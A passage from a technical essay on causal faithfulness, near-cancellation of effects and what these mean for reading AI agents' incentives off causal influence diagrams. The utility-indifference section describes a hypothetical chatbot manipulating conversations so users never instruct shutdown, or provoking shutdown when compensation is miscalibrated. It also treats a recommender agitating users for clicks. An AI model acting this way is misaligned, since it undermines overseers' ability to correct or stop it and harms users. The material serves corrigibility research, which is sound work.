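With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, the recommender gains 4 clicks by agitating people. With $b = 0.4$ instead, it gains 4 clicks by keeping them calm, so it still has an instrumental control incentive on mood. The incentive disappears only when $a$ and $b$ are equal. The diagram is the same in all three cases, so the path criterion wrongly indicates an incentive when $a = b$.

If we draw $a$ and $b$ independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, an exact tie has probability zero. But the two numbers fall within 0.01 of each other about 2% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$.

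Effects can cancel in an experiment's pooled results even when they don't cancel for the agent. Suppose sessions are split evenly between morning and evening. Agitated users make 10 more clicks per hundred users in the morning, because they keep scrolling, and 10 fewer in the evening, because they log off. An experiment that agitates users at random and pools the results will find that mood has no average effect on clicks. But a recommender that sees the time of day can gain 10 clicks per hundred users by agitating them in the morning and 10 by calming them in the evening. The definition of the incentive conditions on what the agent observes, so the incentive is present at both times. Only a recommender that could not see the time would face the same average as the experimenters and have no incentive.

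*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2026) gives a purely statistical version of this cancellation. In one model $X$ and $Y$ always have the same sign, and in another they always have opposite signs. In an equal mixture of the two models, $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

### The measure-zero defence

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the three-variable model, the weights for which $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0$ form a curved surface, which has no volume. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved in 1993 that the unfaithful parameters have zero volume ("measure zero") for every linear model with normally distributed noise. Meek proved the same for discrete variables in 1995 and corrected a mistake in his proof in 1998.

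Zero volume implies zero probability only under a further assumption, which Steel (2006) examines in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*. The assumption cannot hold for every probability distribution, because we would then have to be certain in advance that no two quantities in the world were equal. Steel shows that it does hold if the parameters have a jointly continuous distribution, meaning roughly that each can still vary continuously once we know the others. He compares cancellation to two children changing places in a bathtub without altering the water level at any moment, which would be hard even if they tried.

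The theorems from the 1990s cover particular families of models. Boeken and colleagues prove a similar result for Bayesian networks in general. A Bayesian network is a graph together with a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities from the values of its parents. There is no standard notion of volume when these rules can take any form, so they use a topological notion instead and prove that the faithful networks on any given graph are open and dense. *Open* means that a small enough change to a faithful network leaves it faithful. *Dense* means that every unfaithful network has faithful networks arbitrarily close to it.

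To prove density, Boeken and colleagues take a network that lacks some dependence the graph allows and blend it, variable by variable, with a second network that has that dependence. The second network's rules get weight $\lambda$ and the first's get $1 - \lambda$. A quantity that measures the dependence is a polynomial in $\lambda$ that is nonzero at $\lambda = 1$, so it has only finitely many zeros. Any sufficiently small positive $\lambda$ therefore restores the dependence while hardly changing the network. Because the graph allows only finitely many dependences, the set of networks that have all of them is still open and dense.

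This is weaker than it may sound, because an open and dense set can be small. For example, the Smith–Volterra–Cantor set is built by repeatedly removing pieces from the interval between 0 and 1. Together, the removed pieces are open and dense in the interval, but their total length is only one half. For linear Gaussian and discrete networks, and for some other families with finitely many parameters, the unfaithful parameters also have zero volume. But neither kind of result puts a lower limit on how strong the dependences are.

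### A sketch for instrumental control incentives

A similar argument should work for incentives. What follows is a sketch, for a single decision and variables with finitely many values.

Let each variable's noise term pick one of the finitely many functions from its parents' values to its own. The probabilities of these picks are the model's parameters. Now take an observation $o$, a decision $d_1$ and an alternative $d_0$, and define

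$$g(o, d_1, d_0) = P(o)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{d_1} - \mathcal{U}_{d_1, X_{d_0}} \mid o\,\big].$$

The first term is the utility after $d_1$. The second is the utility after $d_1$ if $X$ alone takes the value it would have had after $d_0$. If $g$ is not zero, an agent that sees $o$ and chooses $d_1$ affects its utility through $X$.

Fixing the noise fixes every value in the model, including both utilities. So $g$ is a sum of constants, each multiplied by the probability of a noise setting, which makes it a polynomial in the parameters. If the diagram has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility, this polynomial is not zero everywhere. To show this, we can adapt the model that Everitt and colleagues used to prove completeness. We hold the observations at $o$, set the first variable on the path to 1 after $d_1$ and 0 after $d_0$, and have every later variable copy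 the one before it. The difference in utility is then 1.

So for each choice of $o$, $d_1$ and $d_0$, the models where $g = 0$ have zero volume. Since there are finitely many choices, the union of these models also has zero volume. In almost every model, the agent therefore affects its utility through $X$ whatever it observes and decides, so we don't need to know which decision is optimal. By the same reasoning, the models where two decisions tie have zero volume, so we can also ignore optimal policies that randomize.

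For instrumental control incentives, this avoids one obstacle to answering Carey's question about how often an incentive that the graph admits is actually present. The obstacle remains for value of information, which depends on whether the best decision changes.

The sketch assumes that all the parameters are free to vary. If designers fix some of the functions, we need an example with a nonzero effect among the models that remain, and there might not be one.

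### Cancellation on purpose

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover objected to the measure-zero defence by pointing out that designers and policymakers do fix parameters. Cartwright argued in 1999 that people who build machines or run social programmes try to offset unwanted side effects, and that they violate faithfulness when they succeed. Hoover made the same point about macroeconomics in 2001. If a policymaker aims for a combination of parameters that makes two effects cancel, the combination's zero volume is no reason to think it rare.

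Steel illustrates the objection with a city that improves its roads. Better roads prevent accidents, but they also encourage speeding, which causes deaths. At first, the net effect is more deaths, so the city hires police to discourage speeding. Because its budget is tight, it hires only enough police to bring the net effect to zero.

Steel replies that trying to cancel an effect is not enough. Some process must actually push the parameters towards cancellation, which he calls selection, and little else may push them away, which he calls homogeneity. Many things disturb the parameters in societies and ecosystems, so he expects homogeneity to be rare there. He accepts that both conditions can hold in gene knockout experiments. Disabling a gene sometimes makes another gene produce more of a similar protein, and laboratory animals are nearly identical genetically, which leaves little to disturb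 the balance. Researchers have found paths that nearly cancel in these experiments.

By Steel's criteria, cancellation is more likely in software than in a road network. A designer can set a number in a reward function exactly, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. But for the effects to cancel, that number may have to offset something less stable, such as how users react to posts.

Evolution can also select for cancellation, as Andersen argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013). Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet we encounter them constantly because we don't pick numbers at random. Organisms are not random draws either, since those that fail to keep their internal conditions stable tend to die. Andersen's example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's salinity changes with the tides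 and seasons. These slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together keep their salt balance steady. The salinity inside the animal is therefore independent of the salinity outside over a wide range, although the two are causally connected. Andersen adds that a near-cancellation misleads researchers just as much if their instruments can't distinguish it from an exact one.

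Weinberger's 2017 paper replies that a coordinated cancellation has a cause, which belongs in the graph. The city hires the right number of police because it responds to how road improvements and speeding affect deaths. If we add its hiring decision as a variable, the possible values include hiring nobody, and road improvements and deaths are no longer independent across all the values. With evolved organisms, the missing variable is survival. Biologists study the animals that survived, and the effects balance among those. Including the animals that died would restore the dependence.

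Weinberger's point also matters for incentives, because a cancellation lasts only as long as the process that maintains it, and an agent might be able to affect that process. If a team regularly adjusts a recommender's reward to offset what it gains by agitating users, and the recommender's behavior can influence the team's estimates, then the diagram needs a path through the team.

### What a thermostat does to correlations

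The city might also work by trial and error, hiring police whenever deaths rise and stopping when they return to the old level. That is feedback, and it can remove correlations without any fine-tuning. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, demonstrates this with simulated control systems. The simplest has two equations:

$$\dot{O} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D.$$

We can read the simulated variables as describing a thermostat. $P$ is the room temperature, $R$ the temperature set on the dial, $O$ the output of the heating and $D$ the effect of everything else, such as the weather. The dot means rate of change, so the heating increases while the room is too cold and decreases while it is too warm.

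Kennaway held $R$ at zero, set $k$ to 100 and let $D$ drift at random over a timescale of about a second, a hundred times slower than the controller's response. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds produced these correlations:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature | yes | 0.043 |
| Heating and weather | no | −0.999 |

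Random variation alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.05 in runs like this, so the first two are indistinguishable from zero. The only strong correlation is between the two variables with no direct link. The thermostat has no sensor for the weather, but the heating has to offset the weather's effect almost exactly to keep the room at a constant temperature.

The near-zero correlation between heating and temperature follows from a line of calculus. With $R = 0$, the temperature is $P = -\dot{O}/k$, so

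$$\int O\,P\,dt = -\frac{1}{k}\int O\,\dot{O}\,dt = -\frac{1}{2k}\big[O^2\big]_{\text{start}}^{\text{end}}.$$

The right-hand side stays small as long as the heating output stays within limits, however long the run. The average product of heating and temperature therefore shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. This does not require a particular value of $k$. Kennaway reports that neither changing the parameters nor collecting more data restores the missing correlations. This does not contradict the measure-zero theorems, which apply to graphs without cycles, because here the heating and the temperature affect each other and so form a cycle.

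Causal influence diagrams have no cycles either, so to represent a thermostat we would have to draw separate nodes for each moment in time. Weinberger's 2023 paper does something similar for the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by closing the throttle as the engine speeds up. A brief change in the engine's workload has a causal path to its speed a hundred steps later, but by then the effect has died away. Weinberger groups this with the dog bite, as an influence that does not reach the end of its path, and concludes that the measure-zero defence does not cover it. He thinks such cases are everywhere but do little harm if modellers use separate models for different timescales, one in which a short-lived disturbance affects the engine's speed and another, for the long run, in which it does not.

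Incentives depend on who is doing the controlling. Suppose the thermostat is the agent, and it loses a point for every degree between the room's temperature and the dial setting. If an unheated room would be at 8 degrees and the dial is set to 20, the heating supplies the missing 12 degrees. Without that effect on temperature, the agent would lose 12 points, so it has a strong instrumental control incentive on temperature. It controls temperature so well that heating and temperature are uncorrelated in the data. The diagram correctly includes the incentive, but someone who deleted the arrow from heating to temperature because of the missing correlation would wrongly rule it out.

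When someone other than the agent controls a variable, the diagram can wrongly suggest that the agent has an incentive to influence it. Suppose human moderators watch users' moods and add calming posts whenever people become agitated, so that by the end of each day everyone is as calm as they would have been anyway. If the recommender's clicks depend only on mood at the end of the day, its posts can't earn it more clicks by changing mood. The diagram still has a path from its posts through mood to clicks. The effect along that path is absent because the moderators cancel it, not by coincidence, so it will stay absent for as long as they keep up.

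### Utility indifference

Some AI safety researchers have proposed using cancellation to remove any incentive an agent might have to resist being switched off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot rewarded for the time a person spends talking to it. The person can tell it to shut down, but the chatbot may be able to steer the conversation so that they never do. *Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the agent a compensating reward when it is told to shut down, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the instruction comes.

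Let $v$ be the reward the chatbot expects if the conversation continues, $s$ the reward it expects if it is shut down, and $c$ the compensation. Manipulation lowers the chance of a shutdown instruction from $p$ to $q$. The chatbot's gain from manipulation, through the instruction, is

$$(p - q)(v - s - c).$$

Suppose $v = 10$, $s = 2$, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$. The chatbot gains $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$ from manipulation without compensation, but nothing with compensation of $c = 8$. Carey and Everitt accordingly say that indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

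The incentive is absent only because the numbers match, which the diagram does not show. The reward still depends on the instruction, and the instruction still depends on what the chatbot says, so the path remains and the criterion still flags it.

If the compensation is 1% too low, at 7.92, the chatbot gains 0.032 from manipulation. If it is 1% too high, at 8.08, the chatbot gains by provoking people into shutting it down. The leftover incentive is a hundredth of the original, but that may not make the behavior any rarer. If manipulation has no downside for the chatbot, an optimal chatbot manipulates just as much for a gain of 0.032 as for a gain of 3.2.

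Errors are likely if the designers estimate $v$ themselves. They might expect the conversation to be worth 10 when the chatbot expects 11, and the chatbot acts on its own estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, therefore specify that designers should do the calculations with the agent's model of the world, even where it differs from the true one. The compensation is then a formula, $c = v - s$, and the gain is zero whatever $v$, $s$, $p$ and $q$ are. This is the exception that the sketch for incentives left open, because the designers have fixed a function so that the polynomial is zero everywhere. The cancellation no longer takes luck, but the system must compute the formula correctly.

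The agent's incentives also depend on which expectation the formula uses. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would expect from a state where someone could press the button. Once in that state, the agent is indifferent to shutting down, but it may still prefer to avoid the state. If it expects 8 from such a state and 10 from a route that avoids the button, it gains 2 by taking that route. Carey calls the results brittle and suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

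Even perfect indifference guarantees little about behavior. Carey and Everitt note that an indifferent agent need not preserve equipment it uses only for shutting down, make sure it receives the right instruction, or avoid building other agents that ignore instructions.

Other methods remove the path itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sell drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband, loses a point each time it asks for identification, and loses a point each time a spot check of 1% of guests finds that it got a wristband wrong. The robot scores highest by giving everyone a wristband. To prevent this, the designers can reward each sale according to whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked identification. That depends on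 the guest's age, which the robot cannot change. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. In a diagram of the new reward, no path runs from the robot's decision at the door through the wristband to the reward for drinks, so the designers don't need to tune the rewards to remove the incentive.

This fix does not suit a shutdown button, because people want the agent to obey the instruction they actually give, not one they would have given hypothetically. Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, suits it better. It evaluates the agent's plans as if an outside intervention had set the instruction, so the agent's own influence on the instruction does not count towards its objective. The agent still has reason to prepare for whatever instruction might come and to avoid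 building agents that would ignore it, but no reason to give the human the information they need to choose the right instruction.

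## How common near-cancellation is

Exact cancellation has probability zero when a model's parameters vary continuously, but nobody can measure an effect exactly. In a finite sample, a correlation of 0.005 can look the same as a correlation of zero. Anyone working from data therefore needs to know how many models come close to cancelling exactly. The parameters that produce near-cancellation form a layer around the zero-volume surface of exact cancellation, and this layer has volume.

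The thickness of the layer that matters depends on the amount of data. With $n$ observations, the sample correlation between two unrelated variables typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 observations. If the true correlation is 0.01, a standard test at the 5% level detects it in only about 17% of samples of that size. Detecting it in 80% of samples takes about 78,000 observations, and the number needed grows a hundredfold each time the correlation shrinks tenfold.

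### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proposed an assumption that excludes the whole layer and not just the surface. They state it for linear models with normally distributed noise, where independence is the same as zero correlation. Take any two variables $X_i$ and $X_j$ and any set $S$ of other variables. The partial correlation $\mathrm{corr}(X_i, X_j \mid X_S)$ is the correlation that remains between the two once we know the variables in $S$. A distribution is $\lambda$-strong-faithful to a graph if

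$$|\mathrm{corr}(X_i, X_j \mid X_S)| > \lambda \quad \text{whenever } X_i \text{ and } X_j \text{ are d-connected given } S.$$

In words, every dependence that the graph allows has to be stronger than the threshold $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back ordinary faithfulness.

The motivation was a negative result about ordinary faithfulness. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, consider the number of cigarettes someone smokes, $X$, a later measure of disease, $Y$, and everything that might cause both, $Z$, which the researchers do not observe. Smoking affects disease with weight $b$, while $Z$ affects smoking with weight $a$ and disease with weight $c$. All three variables have variance 1, so the correlation between smoking and disease is

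$$\mathrm{corr}(X, Y) = b + ac.$$

With $b = 0.72$, $a = 0.9$ and $c = -0.8$, smoking has a large effect on disease but is uncorrelated with it. Faithfulness excludes this model, so a researcher who assumes faithfulness and finds no correlation will conclude that smoking has no effect.

But faithfulness does not exclude the neighbouring models. If $c$ is $-0.79$, the correlation is 0.009, and a researcher needs about 97,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If $c$ is $-0.799$, the correlation is 0.0009, and the researcher needs 9.7 million. For any sample size, some faithful model has the same large effect but a correlation too small to detect with that many people.

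Statisticians describe this as a gap between two kinds of consistency. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each model taken separately, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the *worst* chance across all the models shrinks to zero. For the error of missing a real effect, the second condition is

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \; \sup_{P:\, |\theta(P)| \geq \delta} \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{the test reports no effect}) = 0,$$

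where $\theta(P)$ is the size of the effect in model $P$ and $\delta$ is the smallest effect that the researcher cares about. Only uniform consistency lets a researcher work out in advance how much data will keep the error rate below 5%, say, whichever model is true.

Robins and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, this example has pointwise consistent tests but no uniformly consistent ones, apart from trivial tests that never give a definite answer. The proof covers every kind of test, including Bayesian ones and those that score competing graphs. Measuring more variables does not help if there may still be hidden common causes. A similar result holds without hidden causes if the researcher does not know the variables' time order. A randomised experiment avoids the problem because randomising $X$ removes the arrow from $Z$ to $X$, so the correlation reflects only the effect.

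This is a worst-case result, and the worst cases may be rare. Robins and colleagues agree that they become rarer as the sample grows. A Bayesian with a fixed, smooth prior over the parameters, who gives some probability to there being no hidden common cause, gives less and less weight to models with near-cancellation and ends up with the right answer. But if the Bayesian considers the absence of hidden common causes very unlikely relative to the sample size, they can never settle the question from the data.

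Strong faithfulness restores the guarantee. Zhang and Spirtes prove that when it holds for a fixed $\lambda$ above zero, the standard methods of learning a graph from data are uniformly consistent, even with hidden common causes. The researcher only needs a sample large enough to tell a correlation of $\lambda$ from zero. Zhang and Spirtes also show that, for any given graph and any smooth prior, we can make violations as improbable as we like by choosing a small enough $\lambda$, but that $\lambda$ may be so small that no one could collect enough data to tell it from zero.

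### Surfaces in a cube

Uhler and colleagues measured the volume of the layer to find out how restrictive the assumption is. In their linear models, every arrow has a weight between $-1$ and 1, so a graph's possible weights fill a cube with one dimension per arrow. If the weights are drawn independently and uniformly, the probability that a model violates strong faithfulness is the share of the cube inside the layer.

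For three variables with all three possible arrows, there are three pairs, and we can look at each pair with or without knowing the third variable. That makes six covariances, and each is zero on its own surface:

| Pair | Third variable unknown | Third variable known |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1, X_2$ | $a_{12} = 0$ | $a_{12} - a_{13}a_{23} = 0$ |
| $X_1, X_3$ | $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0$ | $a_{13} = 0$ |
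| $X_2, X_3$ | $a_{23} + a_{12}a_{13} + a_{12}^2 a_{23} = 0$ | $a_{23} = 0$ |

Three of these surfaces are planes, each where one arrow has zero strength. The other three are curved surfaces where real effects cancel each other or cancel a dependence created by conditioning on a collider.

Uhler and colleagues show that every covariance, conditional or not, is zero exactly where some polynomial in the arrow weights is zero, and that we can read the polynomial's terms from the paths in the graph. Larger and denser graphs have more of these polynomials. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 sets of other variables to condition on, which makes 11,520 partial correlations. The polynomials also have higher degrees, because longer paths multiply more weights together. A straight line can cross a surface of degree $d$ up to $d$ times, so a surface of high degree can fold back and forth through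 the cube and have a much larger area than a plane. Thickening each surface by an amount that depends on $\lambda$ therefore fills more of the cube.

Uhler and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general upper bound on the volume, but it contains constants that they cannot compute. A general lower bound is out of reach by the same methods, because some polynomials are never zero and have no surface at all. They therefore derive lower bounds for three particular families of graphs with $p$ variables:

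- In a tree, all arrows point away from a single root and only one path joins any two variables.
- In a cycle, the arrows form one closed loop if we ignore their directions. (Following the directions never leads back to the start, so the graph is still acyclic.)
- In the bipartite graph, the first variable has an arrow to each of $p - 2$ intermediate variables, and each of those has an arrow to the last variable.

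For a tree, the points within 0.01 of the plane where an arrow's weight is zero make up 1% of the cube. A tree with 10 variables has nine arrows, so the chance that none has a weight within 0.01 of zero is $0.99^9$, or about 91%. At least about 9% of models therefore violate strong faithfulness at $\lambda = 0.01$. The other two bounds have the same form, but with a larger exponent because there are more surfaces.

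| Graph | Lower bound on the share of models that fail | Exponent for 10 variables | Bound for 10 variables, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | $1 - (1-\lambda)^{p-1}$ | 9 | 9% |
| Cycle | $1 - (1-\lambda)^{p + \binom{p-1}{2}}$ | 46 | 37% |
| Bipartite | $1 - (1-\lambda)^{(p-2)(2^{p-3}+1)}$ | 1,032 | over 99.99% |

Nothing cancels in a tree because there is never a second path, so its 9% comes entirely from weak arrows. The cycle has only one more arrow than the tree, but closing the loop adds 36 curved surfaces. The proofs for the cycle and the bipartite graph give little detail on how the curved layers overlap, but for the bipartite graph the bound is very close to the shares that Uhler and colleagues found by simulation.

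Some of these failures would not matter in practice, because the usual learning methods do not test every partial correlation. Uhler and colleagues give bounds for the popular PC algorithm that count only the correlations it essentially relies on. The bound for the 10-variable cycle drops to about 25%, and to 17% if we count only correlations between variables that share an arrow. The bounds for the tree and the bipartite graph stay the same.

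### The simulations

The three families are special shapes, so Uhler and colleagues also simulated random graphs with 3, 5 and 10 variables. For each number of variables, they chose several densities, measured by expected neighbourhood size (the average number of other variables that share an arrow with a given variable). At each density, they generated 10,000 random graphs with uniform random weights, computed all the partial correlations, and excluded those below $10^{-12}$, which they treated as true zeros with rounding error. They counted a model as a failure if its smallest remaining partial correlation was below $\lambda$.

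Even sparse graphs failed most of the time. The table shows the results for graphs with 10 variables and an expected neighbourhood size of 2, along with the number of observations that a test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Observations needed | Share of models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 800 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | about 78,000 | about 0.9 |
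| 0.001 | about 7.8 million | about 0.7 |

Even with ten thousand times as much data, about 70% of the models still had at least one dependence that might go undetected. The share was higher for denser graphs and for graphs with more variables.

These failures may be common only because so many of the arrows are weak, and few people would mind if a learning method overlooked an arrow with a weight of 0.005. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with every weight at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size. This removed a large part of the failures in trees. A tree has no second path to offset a dependence, so the dependence can be small only if the path is long. Its covariance is at least $c^{\ell}$ in size, where $c$ is the smallest allowed weight and $\ell$ is the number of arrows. The restriction helped less in cycles, because two large terms can still nearly cancel. It made hardly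 any difference in the bipartite graphs, which have so many parallel paths that some combination nearly always comes close to cancelling. It helped in sparse random graphs but not in dense ones.

The numbers also depend on the assumption that weights are uniformly distributed. All the surfaces pass through the point where every weight is zero, so a distribution that concentrates weights near zero, such as a bell curve, produces more failures, while one that favours weights near $-1$ and 1 produces fewer. Letting weights range from $-r$ to $r$ changes the lower bounds in the same way as replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda / r$. For the 10-variable bipartite graph, weights of up to 10 in size would lower the bound only to about 64%.

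Learning methods can still succeed on real data. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, mention biological studies by Marloes Maathuis and colleagues in which experiments confirmed some of the effects the methods had inferred. When strong faithfulness is violated, at least one dependence is hard to detect, but the rest of the learned graph may be right.

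### One incentive at a time

The simulated failure rates greatly overstate the chance that any particular incentive is tiny, because they count a failure when any of the 11,520 partial correlations is small. A single incentive depends on much less. Value of information depends on how one variable relates to the agent's utility given one set of observations, and an instrumental control incentive depends on how the decision affects utility through one variable.

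The simplest case is a single path from the decision through $X$ to utility. In a linear model, the effect along the path is the product of its weights. If there are $n$ arrows with independent weights, each uniform between $-1$ and 1, the chance that the product is smaller in size than $\varepsilon$ is

$$\Pr\big(|a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n| < \varepsilon\big) = \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{(\ln 1/\varepsilon)^k}{k!}.$$

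To derive this, take logarithms. The size of each weight is uniform between 0 and 1, so $-\ln|a_i|$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The product is below $\varepsilon$ when the sum of $n$ such terms exceeds $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and the right-hand side is the standard formula for that probability. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it gives:

| Arrows on the path | Chance that the effect is below 0.01 |
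|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 32% |

The effect shrinks without any cancellation, because each weight is a fraction and multiplying fractions gives smaller fractions. The recommender influences clicks through opinions, a path with two arrows, so on these assumptions there is a 5.6% chance that its incentive is this weak.

With uniform weights, adding a second path makes a tiny total effect less likely, even though the two paths can cancel. The total effect of two separate two-arrow paths is below 0.01 in magnitude about 2% of the time, compared with 5.6% for either path alone. If a direct arrow runs alongside a two-arrow path, the chance is 1%. A single path has a tiny effect if any one of its weights is small enough, but two paths together have a tiny effect only if both are weak or their effects are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

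Suppose the first variable in the bipartite graph is the agent's decision, the last is the utility, and the other eight are the routes by which the decision affects utility. More than 99.99% of models with this graph violate strong faithfulness at $\lambda = 0.01$, but the effect through any given one of the eight variables is below 0.01 in only 5.6% of models, and the total effect is below 0.01 in less than 1%. The criterion flags all eight variables, and at least one of their effects is below 0.01 in 37% of models, so an analyst who checks all eight should still expect some false alarms.

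These figures also depend on the distribution of weights. If weights range only from $-0.5$ to 0.5, the chance that a two-arrow path has an effect smaller than 0.01 in size rises from 5.6% to 17%. If every weight is at least 0.5 in size, even a four-arrow path has an effect of at least 0.0625 in size, so it never falls below 0.01.

### How a learned diagram loses an arrow

A nearly cancelled or very weak incentive only causes a false alarm when the diagram is correct, but it can cause false reassurance when the diagram is inferred from data.

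Spirtes and Zhang explain the problem with the SGS algorithm, on which the faster PC algorithm is based. It works in three steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables, possibly empty, that makes the two independent. If there is one, delete the line.
3. Use the pattern of independences to work out as many arrow directions as possible.

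The lines that remain after the second step are trustworthy. If no arrow joins two variables in the true graph, some set of other variables d-separates them, so they are independent given that set and the algorithm deletes the line. This argument doesn't use faithfulness. With finite data a spurious line may survive by chance, but a large enough sample keeps that risk as low as we like in every model. The deletions are less reliable. An independence shows that there is no arrow only if we assume that other effects never cancel out an arrow's effect, and in practice the algorithm also deletes a line when the test misses a weak correlation.

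This makes the incentive criteria harder to rely on when the graph is learned from data. They can be used to prove something only when a path is missing, and missing arrows are the part of a learned graph that depends on faithfulness.

Suppose engineers want to learn the recommender's diagram from its logs. For each session they have a score for how provocative the posts were, which the system set at random, a score for how agitated the user became, and the number of clicks. The logs contain only session totals, so the engineers cannot tell whether users became agitated before they clicked or after. In reality the scores follow a linear model with these weights:

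- posts → agitation: 0.31
- posts → clicks: 0.6
- agitation → clicks: 0.5

All three effects are positive, so provocative posts increase clicks both directly and by agitating people. The effect through agitation is $0.31 \times 0.5 = 0.155$, about a fifth of the total.

Posts and agitation have a correlation of about 0.3, which is easy to detect. But the algorithm also checks whether they are independent given clicks. Clicks are a collider, and conditioning on them would exactly cancel the dependence from the arrow between posts and agitation if the arrow's weight were $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. With a weight of 0.31, the partial correlation is 0.007, and a test at the 5% level on 10,000 sessions misses it almost nine times out of ten. When the test misses it, the algorithm deletes the line between posts and agitation.

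It goes on to use the deletion as evidence about the other arrows. Posts and agitation appear to be independent given clicks, so the algorithm infers that clicks are not a collider between them. The engineers know that posts come first, which leaves only one possible graph:

- posts → clicks → agitation

In this graph, clicking makes users agitated. No path leads from agitation to clicks, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on agitation. But the incentive does exist, and it accounts for a fifth of the effect of posts on clicks.

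When weights are drawn uniformly, the arrow's weight is within 0.01 of exact cancellation in about 1% of models. In about two thirds of these, the arrow is stronger than 0.1, so the algorithm may delete an arrow that matters. In a larger graph, the algorithm has more conditioning sets to try, and it deletes the line between two variables if any one of those sets appears to make them independent.

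The engineers would have avoided this mistake if they had known that agitation came before clicks, because they would have had no reason to condition on clicks when testing whether posts cause agitation. Uhler and colleagues point out that when the order is known and there are no hidden common causes, learning the graph only requires testing whether each weight is zero, and near-cancellation is no longer a problem.

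Hidden common causes bring the problem back even when the order is known. Suppose busy users are easily agitated and rarely click, and the logs do not record who is busy. Among otherwise similar sessions, the agitated users then include many busy people, whose low click rates could mask the clicks that agitation causes. By randomising the posts, the engineers could reliably learn that posts agitate people, but they could still miss that agitation causes clicks, because agitation itself is not randomised.

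### Weaker assumptions

Because strong faithfulness so often fails, researchers have looked for weaker assumptions. Zhang and Spirtes had already suggested one, the $k$-Constraint, in 2003. It requires faithfulness and also requires every partial correlation between two variables to be at least $k$ times the weight of the arrow between them. This allows very weak arrows, but a small partial correlation has to mean a small direct effect. Zhang and Spirtes think many social scientists implicitly assume something like this when they drop variables with insignificant coefficients from a regression.

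The same two researchers went further in 2014 with $k$-triangle-faithfulness, which restricts only triangles, meaning sets of three variables with an arrow between each pair. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ form a triangle, and let $e$ be the weight of the arrow between $X$ and $Z$, with all variables scaled to have variance 1. The assumption is that

$$|\mathrm{corr}(X, Z \mid W)| \geq k\,|e|$$

for every set $W$ that leaves the path through $Y$ open. If $Y$ is a collider on that path, these are the sets that contain $Y$, and otherwise they are the sets that do not.

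This assumption still excludes the failure in the recommender's logs. Posts, agitation and clicks form a triangle, and the partial correlation between posts and agitation given clicks is only about 0.025 times the weight of the arrow between them, so the example violates the assumption for any $k$ above 0.025. An analyst who adopts the assumption still assumes that near-cancellation does not occur, but only in triangles and only relative to the strength of the arrow.

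Spirtes and Zhang prove that a more cautious version of the SGS algorithm is uniformly consistent under this assumption, if there are no hidden common causes. Their standard of success is also more lenient, because the algorithm may miss an arrow if its weight is small. When the algorithm deletes a line, it marks the pair only as "apparently nonadjacent". Before changing that to "definitely nonadjacent", it generally has to check that the independences implied by each graph it has not ruled out hold in the data. If the check fails, it returns "Unknown" for the weight of every arrow.

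To be this cautious, the algorithm needs more computation and has to condition on larger sets of variables, which makes some of its tests less sensitive. It can also leave a lot undecided. When an arrow joins every pair of variables and their order is unknown, as in a three-variable diagram of posts, agitation and clicks, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, and "Unknown" is the right answer. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their assumption is much more likely to hold than strong faithfulness, and they leave open how well the algorithm performs on samples of realistic size.

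*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the result from linear models with normal noise to distributions that need not belong to any particular family. It too assumes no hidden common causes, and leaves open whether the result holds without that assumption.

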